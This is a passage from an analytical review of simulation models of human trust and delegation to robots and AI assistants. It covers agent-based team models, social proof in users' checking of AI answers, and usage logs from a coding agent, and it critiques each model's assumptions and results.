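If starting trust matters as much as the model implies, changing it should change performance. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, tested this with a later system dynamics model of operators working with an automatic scheduler. After checking the model against three sets of data, Clare used it to predict the effect of priming, or giving people information or impressions that raise or lower their trust before they begin. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* describes an experiment in which three groups of operators received different levels of priming.

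Clare found that people who often played computer games were more likely to overtrust the automation. Among gamers, those primed to trust it less performed 10 per cent better than those primed to trust it more, and Clare reports that the model predicted the effects of priming accurately. This is much stronger evidence than the fit to the rescue data, because the experimenters influenced trust instead of choosing a value afterwards to match the behaviour. The cause is still somewhat uncertain, because telling people that a scheduler makes mistakes may not only lower their trust but also suggest that they are supposed to intervene.

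### A simulation of intervention without trust

Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, simulated teams of four to ten robots doing jobs in a nuclear facility, such as mapping an area or moving barrels. Their model has no variable for trust, and the paper mentions trust only in the titles of works it cites. The simulated operator never decides whether to delegate, because the researchers fix the operator's role before each run.

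A robot's chance of failing a task depends on the task's difficulty and on the radiation the robot has absorbed, both on scales up to 100:

chance of failure = (radiation dose + difficulty) ÷ 200

Bolarinwa and colleagues use "collaboration" to mean that the operator takes over a randomly chosen robot and completes its assigned task by remote control, which cuts the difficulty to a third. For a robot with a dose of 40 and a task of difficulty 60, the chance of failure falls from 0.50 to 0.30. They use "intervention" to mean that the operator takes the robot away for a different job, so its assigned task fails and another robot has to do it. Gao and colleagues count driving a search robot to a better room as an intervention, but it is closer to what Bolarinwa and colleagues call collaboration.

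Each run contained seven requests that the robots could complete, and each request consisted of several tasks. These are the averages over 40 runs when a central planner assigned the tasks:

| Robots | Operator's role | Successful requests | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 5.85 | 9.50 |
| 4 | Collaboration | 6.37 | 5.25 |
| 4 | Intervention | 3.85 | 17.90 |
| 10 | None | 6.45 | 6.33 |
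| 10 | Collaboration | 6.88 | 3.55 |
| 10 | Intervention | 6.20 | 14.18 |

Bolarinwa and colleagues recommend avoiding human intervention where possible. But their model assumes that intervention always makes the assigned task fail and that collaboration makes the task easier. The simulated harm from intervention and benefit from collaboration follow from these assumptions, so neither result is evidence about what happens when a real operator takes over from a robot that is doing badly.

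The effect of team size is more informative because the researchers built it in less directly. Intervention adds about eight failed tasks whether the team has four robots or ten. With four robots, it also reduces successful requests by two per run, but with ten the reduction is only 0.25, because other robots can usually finish the work in time. An operator with spare robots can therefore take one away with little effect on successful requests, at least if handling the larger team takes no extra effort. Bolarinwa and colleagues did not simulate the operator's workload, and they suggest adding it, along with human error and variation in the operator's decisions.

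## Agent-based simulations of human-robot teams

An agent-based model gives every person and robot its own state and rules, so members of one team can trust the same robots to different degrees. By contrast, Gao and colleagues simulated one average operator, and Bolarinwa and colleagues fixed the operator's role before each run. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) describes an agent-based model and compares it with *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of what makes people trust robots.

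In Kalluri's simulations, the team with the least reliable robots ended up trusting them most. How far this result applies to real operators depends on how trust changes in the model and whether it affects the agents' behavior.

### People, robots and tasks

Each simulated person has a trust level from 0 to 100, along with levels of expertise, stress, experience with robots and general willingness to trust. Each robot has a fixed reliability and settings for how transparent it is, how warm it seems and how often it reports its status. Tasks differ in difficulty, how visible their outcomes are and whether they need a person and a robot to work together.

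One step of the simulation represents about a minute, and a typical run lasts 2,000 steps, or about 33 hours. Each step has nine parts:

1. The program updates people's stress and experience and the robots' batteries.
2. People and robots without a task move towards an available one.
3. Those who have reached a task work on it.
4. The program matches partners for tasks that need more than one.
5. Robots sometimes report their status to people nearby.
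6. People update their trust according to the outcomes they have observed.
7. The program decides whether finished tasks succeeded and frees the people and robots involved.
8. New tasks appear from time to time.
9. The program calculates the team's performance.

Trust rises at a rate of 1.5 and falls at a rate of 2.0, so a failure should matter about 1.33 times as much as a success. But Kalluri also lists an asymmetry factor of 1.5 and says that failures had 1.5 times the effect of successes. Kalluri gives no equation that combines these numbers, and says only that transparency, the person's character and experience, and the visibility of the task also affect how much trust changes.

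The paper also does not give a formula for success. A robot's reliability sets its chance of succeeding, a task's difficulty sets the capability it requires, and stress makes people perform worse. Success clearly depends on more than reliability, because teams whose robots were 90 per cent reliable succeeded at only 64 per cent of their tasks.

### Does trust decide who does the work?

In Kalluri's model, people and robots each look for work, and the program pairs them when a task needs it, rather than people handing tasks to robots. According to the paper's overview, trust affects people's willingness to collaborate with robots, which could influence the pairing. However, the paper gives no level of trust below which a person refuses a robot partner. Kalluri fixed the robots' autonomy for each scenario at between 30 and 90 per cent.

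Trust seems to have little effect on the work, if any. Across five scenarios, people and robots were busy at least 99.4 per cent of the time, so they were rarely idle for lack of a partner they trusted. This isn't conclusive, because people who refused to work with robots could have kept busy on their own tasks.

The number of tasks each team finished is more informative. Kalluri's productivity figures are nearly proportional to the success rate, which suggests that they count only successful tasks. If so, teams finished between 129 and 135 tasks per run, successful or not, in every scenario (productivity divided by success rate), even though average trust ranged from 38 to 73.

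Kalluri also changed one setting at a time to see how much of the variation in each result it explained. How often robots communicated explained 20 per cent of the variation in trust, but only 1 per cent in task success and almost none in productivity. Transparency explained 17 per cent of the variation in trust and 3 per cent in both task success and productivity. If trust strongly affected how the team worked, settings that raised trust should also have changed performance, though they might not have if people and robots were about equally good at the tasks, since it would then matter little who did them.

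Kalluri interprets these figures differently, suggesting that communication and transparency may affect performance through trust. But changing one setting at a time measures its whole effect on performance, including any part that passes through trust. When the whole effect is close to zero, the part that passes through trust must also be small, unless an opposing effect cancels it out.

Kalluri has released the program, so other researchers could test this by holding everyone's trust at 20 in one set of runs and at 80 in another. If the teams performed equally well in both, trust would have little effect on performance in the model.

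### Reassigning work when trust is low

In contrast, Baber and colleagues propose a rule in which trust affects who gets a job. Their maze simulation has four agents: a leader, a collector of tokens, an agent that goes through gates, and a neutral agent that follows the leader and helps others. Red squares hold tokens for the collector but trap some of the others. The team aims to get everyone out by the shortest route, which can conflict with an agent's own goal, such as collecting as many tokens as possible.

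Trust in an agent depends on whether it can do the job and is free to do it (capability), how likely it is to succeed (predictability), and whether it respects the team's goals and its moral and legal limits (integrity). An agent moves up or down the "ladder of trust" as its team-mates learn more about it.

Normally, the most suitable agent gets the job. If its team-mates have little trust in it, the job may go to the next most suitable agent instead, provided that this one is also likely to stay within the team's limits. With a threshold θ, a modeller could write the rule as:

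choose the most suitable agent whose trust is above θ

Suppose an agent is stuck in a trap. For helping team-mates, the neutral agent has the top score of 3, the collector has 1 and the other two have 0. If the neutral agent has ignored earlier calls for help and trust in it is below θ, the collector is assigned the job, but with a score of 1 it can do only part of the job without support. For gathering tokens, the collector has a score of 3 and everyone else has 0, so if the team stops trusting the collector, nobody can replace it.

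The rule therefore needs to account for how much worse the replacement would be. An expected-value calculation does this automatically, and would sometimes favor a distrusted specialist over a trusted agent that can't do the job. The rule may also count capability twice, because a less capable agent is both less suitable and less trusted.

Baber and colleagues report that their combined measure of trust rises and falls during a mission, as they expected. They don't give a value for the threshold, performance figures or a comparison with a team that ignores trust, and the simulation had no human participants. It illustrates a rule for dividing work but doesn't test whether the rule helps a team or whether people would follow it.

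Explicit thresholds for delegation are common in models of single operators but hard to find in simulations of whole teams. Kalluri's review of recent team models includes a 2024 model by Obi and colleagues that uses trust when allocating tasks among several people and robots, and work by Zahedi and colleagues on robots that account for human trust when they plan. The review does not describe either as having a level of trust at which a person hands over a task.

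### Why the least reliable robots were trusted most

Kalluri ran each of the five scenarios 50 times, with five people and five robots. The scenarios differed in the trust that people started with as well as in the robots' reliability:

| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Final trust | Change | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 | 63.8% |
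| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 | 50.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 | 50.9% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 | 57.0% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 | 33.4% |

The team with the unreliable robots finished with the highest trust because it started with the highest. Its trust rose by 3 points, the smallest gain, while trust in the most reliable robots rose by 18 points, the largest. Comparing gains only roughly corrects for the different starting points, because trust may rise more easily from a low one. The most reliable robots were also the most transparent and communicated most often, so reliability may not explain all of the 18-point gain.

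Kalluri describes the result as dangerous overtrust and warns that working with unreliable automation for a long time can inflate trust despite repeated failures. However, most of the overtrust was there from the start. Kalluri gave the team an initial trust of 70 in robots that were 40% reliable, a gap of 30 points if one point of trust is treated as equal to one percentage point of reliability. The simulation widened that gap by only 3 points, to 33. The paper's measure of miscalibration seems to support the warning, but it closely matches the final gap and so includes the initial 30 points.

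The same applies to the trust recovery scenario, which had the largest gap at 52 points. That gap began at 70 points, so the team's trust became better calibrated during the run.

Surprisingly, trust still rose slightly in a team that failed at two-thirds of its tasks. With the illustrative weights in Guo and Yang's model, trust in a robot that succeeds 40 per cent of the time would settle at about 0.21. In the plant experiments, trust also fell after faults. The small rise would be more believable if the simulated people had reason to expect the robots to improve, but the robots' reliability never changes.

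Reliability had surprisingly little effect on trust in a larger set of 2,430 runs, in which Kalluri combined three levels each of reliability, transparency, communication and collaboration. The published variance figures imply that average trust differed by only 5 to 6 points across reliabilities of 40, 70 and 90 per cent. Raising the frequency of communication from 20 to 80 per cent changed average trust by almost as much, about 5 points. The starting values in the five scenarios spanned 50 points, so differences in the robots were unlikely to change the final order.

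Starting values also determined the final order in Gao and colleagues' rescue model. Real teams may well differ in their starting expectations too, but if starting values largely determine a simulation's results, the modeller needs to measure them in real teams.

A delegation threshold would probably change Kalluri's other main conclusion, that a team can perform well with low trust. If each person used the robots only when their trust was above 50, most people in the trust recovery scenario would never use the best robots, because average trust rises only from 20 to 38. In the unreliable scenario, most people would use the worst robots throughout the run.

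Kalluri suggests that the low-trust team did well because people could directly verify the actions of its transparent robots. However, none of the nine parts of a simulation step includes verification. The simpler explanation is that the team had the most reliable robots and used them regardless of trust.

### How trust can rise when most tasks fail

Kalluri also measured asymmetry by dividing the total loss of trust in a run by the total gain. The ratio averaged 0.53 with robots that were 30 per cent reliable, so gains exceeded losses even when robots failed most of the time. It fell to 0.13 with robots that were 90 per cent reliable.

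Successes alone can't explain this. Suppose a person sees 100 outcomes from robots that are 30 per cent reliable:

- 30 successes raise trust by 30 × 1.5 = 45.
- 70 failures lower it by 70 × 2.0 = 140.
- The ratio of losses to gains is 140 ÷ 45 = 3.1.

A ratio of 0.53 would require gains totalling 264, with about 83 per cent coming from something other than successful tasks. This assumes that visibility and the other influences change gains and losses equally. These other gains would probably come from the robots' status reports and the experience of working together, since more communication and collaboration each raised trust in Kalluri's tests.

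Kalluri concludes that even if a failure reduces trust more than a success restores it, total losses need not exceed total gains, as long as failures are rare enough or people have other ways to regain trust. The arithmetic is sound, and if only failures and successes changed trust, losses would be 0.15 of gains at 90 per cent reliability. But at 30 per cent reliability, the conclusion depends on the other sources of trust, which Kalluri built into the model. To learn whether real operators behave this way, researchers could show people the same failures while varying how often the robot reports its status.

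The results also fall outside Kalluri's own target. Kalluri reports choosing the loss rate to produce a ratio between 1.3 and 1.7, but the overall average was 0.31. Kalluri presents this gap as an extension of the theory rather than a failed validation. Part of the gap arises because the target of about 1.5 compares the effect of one failure with that of one success, while the simulated ratio compares totals over a whole run.

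Total gains and losses in trust must be small. In the unreliable scenario, trust rose by 3.2 points and losses were 55% of gains. If these gains and losses account for the whole change, the average person gained about 7 points and lost about 4 in 33 hours. Yet the team failed at roughly 86 tasks. People notice outcomes within 10 units in a 33-by-33 space, so each person should see about 25 of these failures if tasks are spread evenly. At 2 points each, those failures would lower a person's trust by about 50 points.

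The listed rates therefore can't be the number of points trust moves after each outcome. Either other parts of the model make each change much smaller, or something left out of the ratio pulls trust back. A modeller reusing the rates should take the full update rule from the program instead of copying the two numbers from the paper.

### Comparing the model with the meta-analysis

To validate the model, Kalluri compared its correlations with benchmarks attributed to the 2021 meta-analysis. For each of eight settings, the program ran 50 times at each of ten levels, and Kalluri calculated how strongly the setting correlated with trust:

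| Setting | Benchmark (95% interval) | Simulated correlation | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.60 (0.54 to 0.65) | 0.59 | Yes |
| Transparency | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.38 | Yes |
| Warmth | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.34 | No |
| Communication | 0.45 (0.37 to 0.52) | 0.41 | Yes |
| Expertise | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.36) | 0.14 | No |
| Willingness to trust | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.15 | Yes |
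| Experience with robots | 0.22 (0.14 to 0.30) | 0.06 | No |
| Collaboration | 0.27 (0.15 to 0.38) | 0.39 | No |

Four of the eight correlations fell inside their intervals. Kalluri also reports a rank correlation of 0.833, which measures how closely the two sets of results agree on the order of the settings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The rounded figures in the table give 0.79 when tied values share a rank, which is still fairly strong agreement.

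The benchmarks are less specific than they appear in the table. Transparency, warmth and communication share a benchmark because Kalluri used one average for robot attributes in general. The simulated effect of warmth did not match that average, but it may still match the effect of warmth in experiments. Kalluri also used the meta-analysis to choose the rate at which trust rises, so the comparison is not a fully independent test.

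The general order of the benchmarks is plausible. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* reports that the 2021 analysis confirmed the finding by Hancock, Billings and colleagues in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011) that the robot influences trust more than the person's characteristics do. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) adds that the 2021 analysis identified two new human factors, people's expectations of the robot's performance and their satisfaction with the interaction. Kalluri's model includes neither factor.

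The asymmetry ratio of 1.50 has weaker support. Kalluri attributes it to the 2021 analysis, but it does not appear in the abstract of *Evolving Trust in Robots* or in these two later summaries. Modellers also cannot derive it from the correlations in the table, because a correlation between reliability and trust shows that people tend to trust reliable robots more, but not whether one failure lowers trust more than one success raises it. They should trace the figure to the data behind it before they use it.

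Kalluri also gives two different sizes for the meta-analysis, 69 studies with 7,769 participants and 142 studies with 7,458. The second pair is the sum of six categories in the paper's list of benchmarks, so a study in two categories may count twice.

### What a matching correlation can show

The model would have contradicted the experiments if warmth had affected simulated trust more than reliability did, or if more reliable robots had lowered trust. A match is therefore some evidence that the model correctly represents the direction and relative strength of the influences on trust.

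The correlation between reliability and trust is a poor measure of how much trust changes. If one model raises trust by 6 points when reliability goes from 40 to 90 per cent, and another raises it by 30 points but has five times as much random variation, the two models will have the same correlation. Yet an operator whose trust starts 20 points below the threshold will begin to delegate only in the second. Adding 30 points to everyone's trust would also leave the correlation unchanged, though it could take a whole team across the threshold.

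A correlation also depends on the range of conditions a modeller chooses. Kalluri varied reliability from 10 to 100 per cent and obtained a correlation of 0.59. If the relationship is linear and random variation stays the same, using only the levels from 60 to 100 per cent would reduce the correlation to about 0.34, and the same simulated people would fail the test. For a fair comparison, a modeller would have to use the range of reliability that participants experienced in the original experiments.

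The benchmarks' most important limitation for studying delegation is that they cover what influences trust but not how trust affects what people do. A model could match all eight even if its simulated people used every robot or none. A direct test would give simulated people the same robot, tasks and payoffs as the participants in an experiment, then compare the two groups' choices. Mangalindan and colleagues' grocery task offers a suitable result to reproduce, since reliance on the robot for hard objects dropped sharply when trust was low. A team simulation that reproduced this drop without being tuned to it would provide evidence about delegation that matching correlations cannot.

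## Simulating users who observe one another

Someone who uses an AI assistant at work can often see whether colleagues check its answers. If most of them paste the answers straight into their reports, checking can start to look like wasted effort. The steps Kalluri describes for human-robot teams do not include this influence. Ahana Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, built it into an agent-based model of 400 people who each use the same assistant for 100 tasks.

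### Accept, verify or work alone

On each task, a simulated user works alone, accepts the assistant's answer unchecked or verifies it. An answer may be right (worth 1 point), partly right (0.5) or wrong (0). The user has a belief about the probability of each, and their trust is the score they expect:

T = right + ½ × partly right

The user values the three options as follows:

working alone = chance of success − effort

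accepting unchecked = T − cost of using the assistant

verifying = right + partly right × ½(1 + repair) + wrong × noticing × chance of success alone − cost of using the assistant − cost of checking

"Repair" is how much of the shortfall in a partly right answer the user can make up, and "noticing" is the chance that the user spots a wrong answer and solves the task themselves. On harder tasks, users are worse at both, and checking takes more effort.

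In an invented example, a user thinks the assistant is right 60 per cent of the time, partly right 20 per cent and wrong 20 per cent, so T is 0.70. Repair and noticing are both 0.5. Checking takes 0.10 of effort, and using the assistant takes none. Working alone succeeds 60 per cent of the time and takes 0.10 of effort. That makes working alone worth 0.50, accepting 0.70 and verifying 0.71.

The user chooses by a logit rule, in which the chance of each option is proportional to e^(k × value). Biswas sets k, the user's decisiveness, to 10 (and writes it as θ). This user works alone 6 per cent, accepts 45 per cent and verifies 49 per cent of the time.

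Social proof is the tendency to treat what others do as a sign of what is normal or sensible. Biswas represents it as a bonus for accepting the assistant's work without checking it, equal to s times the share of the user's contacts who did so on the last task. If s is 0.3 and half the contacts accepted without checking, the bonus is 0.15. With that bonus, the user accepts without checking 78 per cent of the time and verifies only 19 per cent of the time.

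The user's trust is still 0.70. Social proof has lowered the threshold θ for accepting an answer, so a trust questionnaire would not detect the change.

### Why checking teaches users more

A user who checks an answer learns how good it was and gives that result full weight. A user who accepts it unchecked gives the result less weight and tends to overestimate the answer's quality. Suppose the beliefs in the example are based on the equivalent of ten past answers, and the next answer is wrong. If the user checks it and counts it as one full wrong answer, trust falls from 0.70 to 0.64. If the user doesn't check it and counts it as three-tenths of a partly right answer, trust falls only to 0.69.

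In this model, the users who rely on the assistant most learn the least about it, whereas in earlier models the gap in learning arose when operators took over by hand and stopped seeing what the automation could do.

The rule overstates how much people learn by checking. As Biswas describes it, users who verify an answer always update their beliefs according to its true quality, even if they fail to notice that it is wrong when deciding what to do with it. The professionals in Ma and colleagues' study who reviewed a flawed notebook and missed its central error would have learned nothing bad about the agent.

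The simulated effect on trust was modest. With a poor assistant, final trust was 0.497 when users observed its quality through verification and 0.534 when they didn't. Biswas presents this as reproducing algorithm aversion, the sharp loss of trust that follows a visible error. But algorithm aversion often leads people to reject an algorithm that would outperform them, whereas trusting a poor assistant less is good calibration.

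### Difficult tasks and poor assistants

Biswas's measure of overreliance adds up the points lost on answers that users accept unchecked. Accepting a wrong answer counts as 1, accepting a partly right one counts as 0.5, and the total is averaged over all tasks. Regret is the value users lose compared with someone who always picks the option with the highest true expected value. These are the results before users can observe one another:

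| Assistant | Tasks | Overreliance | Final trust | Accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Easy | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Good | Hard | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Poor | Easy | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Poor | Hard | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

Across a finer range of settings, overreliance rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest. A better assistant reduced it to 0.16 on hard tasks.

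This overreliance score, like Ding and colleagues' count of over-trust events, partly reflects bad luck. If an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, partly right 10 per cent and wrong 10 per cent, a perfectly calibrated user who always accepts its answers still scores 0.15. Biswas therefore treats regret as the main measure.

The regret of 0.44 for a good assistant on hard tasks needs verifying, however. Biswas attributes it to users who defer to the assistant even when their own answer would be better, but if accuracy is the average score, better answers could gain these users at most 0.16 points. The other 0.28 would have to come from saved effort, and the penalty for checking never exceeds 0.20. Comparing regret between conditions that share the same tasks and assistant is safer.

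### Learning from other people's experience

Users in a network can also learn from the results their contacts get. Biswas found that this brought their trust levels closer together but barely changed the average. With a poor assistant and hard tasks, overreliance stayed between 0.30 and 0.31, whether the network was random or had a few highly connected users (hubs).

If two users with trust of 0.4 and 0.8 each move a quarter of the way towards the other, they end at 0.5 and 0.7, and the average is still 0.6. The average changes if only one of them moves. A hub can have this effect because many users listen to it, but only if it shares its opinion. When users shared results instead, even very trusting hubs raised average trust only from 0.513 to 0.516, because everyone's results came from the same assistant.

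When users passed on opinions, hubs had more influence. Average trust was 0.530 when hubs were no more or less trusting than others, 0.549 when they began with high trust and 0.455 when they began with low trust. Distrustful hubs also reduced overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272. A company that wants its staff to check the assistant's work more often might therefore start with the people whose opinions spread furthest.

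Other people's results can even be a better guide than one's own. In another simulation, *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (2025), students who avoided an AI assistant worked out its quality sooner than those who used it, because users reacted to random changes in their own scores while avoiders learned from an average over the network.

### When unchecked use becomes visible

Social proof has a much larger effect than shared experience. When the assistant was poor and the tasks were hard, adding social proof raised overreliance from about 0.30 to 0.51 in both kinds of network. As s rose from 0 to 0.6, the share of tasks on which users verified the answer fell from 29 to 0.2 per cent.

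The direction of this result follows from the assumption that users find accepting answers more attractive when they see others do it. Its size depends on s, and a value of 0.6 represents very strong influence. When all of a user's contacts accept answers without checking them, an assistant with an expected score of 0.4 is as attractive as a perfect one would be without social proof.

Biswas then tested three remedies with s at 0.3:

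| Condition | Overreliance | Tasks verified | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked use visible | 0.49 | 4% | 0.22 |
| Cheaper checking | Not stated | 12% | 0.24 |
| Social proof cut to 60 per cent of its strength | 0.39 | 17% | 0.20 |
| Verification also visible | 0.00 | 100% | 0.07 |

Biswas concludes that changing what users see others do works better than reducing the penalty for checking, but the remedies were not equally strong. Visible verification had a social influence of 1.0, more than three times that of visible unchecked use, so once everyone verified, the bonus for joining them equaled the payoff for a right answer. Weaker versions of visible verification achieved only a partial recovery. Reducing the penalty for checking by three-quarters adds about 0.11 to the payoff from checking on a typical hard task, far less than the bonus of nearly 0.3 for accepting an answer unchecked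 when almost everyone does so.

Regret rose slightly as checking became easier, but users were not necessarily worse off. Easier checking improves the best available choice, so users who still don't check fall further behind it. When Biswas varied the model's settings one at a time for hard tasks and a poor assistant, the effort of checking affected overreliance more than any other setting. These results give designers little reason to give up on making checks easier.

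Universal checking also suits this environment unusually well. With a good assistant and easy tasks, seeing others check their answers could lead people to spend time verifying answers that rarely need it.

### When a population could get stuck

To find out when social proof could create two stable states, Biswas simplified the choice to accepting unchecked or being careful. Let u be the share of users who accept unchecked, and A the advantage of being careful when nobody else accepts unchecked. The population settles where

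u = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(su − A)))

The right-hand side is an S-shaped curve that gives the share of users who accept without checking after seeing a share u do so. Two stable states are possible only if the curve's slope exceeds 1 somewhere. Its steepest slope is ks ÷ 4, so ks must be above 4.

With k at 10 and s at 0.6, ks is 6. The turning points, where a stable state appears or disappears, are at

u = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4 ÷ 6)) = 0.21 and 0.79

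Putting these shares into the equation gives A of about 0.26 and 0.34. Two stable states exist only when the advantage of being careful lies between these two values.

If A is 0.30, for example, the stable shares are 7 and 93 per cent, with a tipping point at 50 per cent. A population that starts with 45 per cent accepting without checking falls to 43, 39 and 34 per cent, and eventually to 7. One that starts at 55 per cent rises to 57, 61 and 66 per cent, and eventually to 93.

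This produces hysteresis in a whole population. Suppose everyone starts careful and A slowly falls, perhaps because deadlines get tighter. Unchecked use rises gradually to 21 per cent, then jumps to about 96 per cent as A drops below 0.26. Restoring A to 0.30 does not undo the jump. A has to rise above 0.34 before unchecked use falls to about 4 per cent.

This did not happen in the full simulation. Populations that began with low trust and those that began with high trust ended in the same state at every value of s, even with k at 30. Biswas's abstract describes the population as tipping into overreliance, but the later results show a smooth change, and Biswas expects real overreliance to build up gradually. Biswas's explanation is that users differ, a finite population behaves somewhat randomly, and A changes as users learn, all of which keep the system away from the narrow range where it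 could get stuck.

The published averages suggest a simpler reason. With strong social proof, nearly everyone accepts unchecked and overreliance is 0.52. Without it, overreliance is 0.30, so roughly 58 per cent of choices must already be unchecked. In the simplified equation with k at 10, that share corresponds to an A of about −0.03, well below the range's lower limit of 0.26. Being careful had no advantage, so the population had no careful state to get stuck in. Raising k to 30 widens the range to between 0.13 and 0.47, but −0.03 is still outside it. A fairer test for lock-in would use tasks on which checking has a clear advantage.

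### Personal thresholds and tipping points

The idea that people wait for others to act is much older than AI assistants. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the share of a group they must see join in before they do. The group's tipping point depends on how its members' thresholds are distributed.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, with riot thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the riot ends with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical, so we can infer little about what people wanted from the number who rioted.

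Staff at two companies may trust an assistant equally, yet end up checking the assistant's answers at one company and not at the other. A modeller who estimated each person's trust threshold θ from the company's overall rate of checking could be badly wrong.

Biswas's simplified model connects the two kinds of personal threshold. A very decisive user stops being careful when su is greater than A, so their threshold in Granovetter's sense is A ÷ s. If s is 0.6, a user whose advantage from being careful is 0.30 waits until half the others accept unchecked, and one whose advantage is 0.12 waits until a fifth do. Greater trust in the assistant reduces A, which lowers the user's threshold.

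People's values of A probably vary for several reasons. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) attributes differences in algorithm use to how well people expect an algorithm to perform and how much trust they require before following it.

Granovetter's crowds are so sensitive partly because each person follows their threshold exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the sharp thresholds with a logit rule, which lets people sometimes depart from them. They simulated 100 groups of 100 people, with thresholds averaging 25 per cent. Under the sharp rule, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. Under the logit rule, every group reached full participation within 25 steps, although people departed from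 their thresholds only about 3 per cent of the time on average. An occasional early joiner was enough to carry a group past a gap in thresholds that would have stalled it under the sharp rule.

Individual randomness can therefore make a large group more predictable and less dependent on its starting point, which fits the smooth change in Biswas's simulation. Outcomes in groups of ten remained hard to predict, so a small team might keep or lose the habit of checking largely by chance.

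### Evolutionary models of delegation

Delegation can also spread because it benefits the people who delegate. In evolutionary models, people copy more successful strategies, and researchers calculate which ones become common. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models and experiments in which a group must reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when members chose or programmed an artificial agent to play for them, and in one evolutionary model, choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial option in the long run.

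Most participants in the experiments nevertheless said they would prefer to play for themselves, perhaps because the gains were shared so unequally. A model in which the strategy with the highest payoff spreads would not capture this reluctance. Han and colleagues call for experiments to validate such models and for models that include people's departures from rational choice.

### What people do when they see others use AI

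Biswas offers the simulation's results as hypotheses and reports no data from people. Researchers could test them by giving groups the same assistant and tasks, then varying whether members see others' unchecked answers, their checks or only their results. Seeing unchecked answers should reduce verification, seeing checks should increase it, and seeing only results should make members' trust more similar without changing the average.

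The closest existing experiments test whether people copy others' use of an algorithm. In *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information* (2024), 254 people forecast share prices and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or an algorithm's. Of those told that 36 per cent of an earlier group had used the algorithm, 52 per cent chose it, compared with 65 per cent of those told that 71 per cent had. The algorithm was more accurate, so in this case copying others helped.

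These figures also give a rough estimate of the strength of social proof. Raising the reported share by 36 points raised use by 13 points, or about 0.37 points per point of reported share. A rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.71, which is below the one-for-one response that two stable states require. But participants were reading about strangers, made a single choice and had no option to verify. Colleagues they see every day might influence them more.

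Whether a population gets stuck also depends on k. Biswas set k to 10, close to the 10.8 estimated from the Milan students' stated intentions, but the paid choices in Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju's experiment gave an estimate of only about 1.9. With k that low, a population would get stuck only if s exceeded 2.1, which means social proof would have to count for more than two right answers.

People may follow others partly to avoid regret. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) asked participants to imagine being a new analyst whose report had disappointed a client. Participants reported more regret when the analyst had gone against the firm's usual practice. They also reported more regret over consulting an AI tool than a senior colleague, but less so when using AI was the norm. Whether the norm came from colleagues or a manager made no significant difference.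 The scenario fixed the analyst's choice, so the experiment measured imagined regret rather than reliance.

Kornowicz and colleagues also cite *Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018), an experiment in which people solving mazes paid for help from an imperfect algorithm. Seeing that others had used the algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. If that holds for AI assistants, publishing an assistant's error rate may have little effect on how much people use it in an office where everyone can see colleagues accepting its answers.

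The closest evidence on verification itself is observational. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of AI agents and found that requests for sources or evidence came later, or not at all, in highly visible threads. Popularity may have discouraged people from asking, or popular threads may have covered topics that prompted fewer questions. The Reddit users were also discussing AI rather than deciding whether to check its work.

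Biswas suggests using logs of AI-assisted work to measure how often people verify answers and how this changes with what they see colleagues do. The model keeps the assistant's quality and the network fixed, but real assistants get updates and people change teams. Testing for lock-in would require the same design as testing a single operator for hysteresis, with some groups starting in the habit of checking and others not.

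## Records from deployed systems

The logs that Biswas proposes to study already exist for some products. A company that runs a software agent can record every action its users approve and every time they stop it, for far more people than an experiment could recruit. Accident investigations and field studies of drivers also record delegation where mistakes have real consequences. None of the records described here pairs a choice with a trust rating made just before it.

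### More automatic approval, more interruption

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In early 2026, it asked the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users, using data from all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

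People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, which lets the agent act without manual approval, about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

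A model with one trust value and fixed thresholds cannot make automatic approvals and interruptions rise or fall together. If experience raises trust, people should approve more automatically and interrupt less, and if it lowers trust, they should do the opposite.

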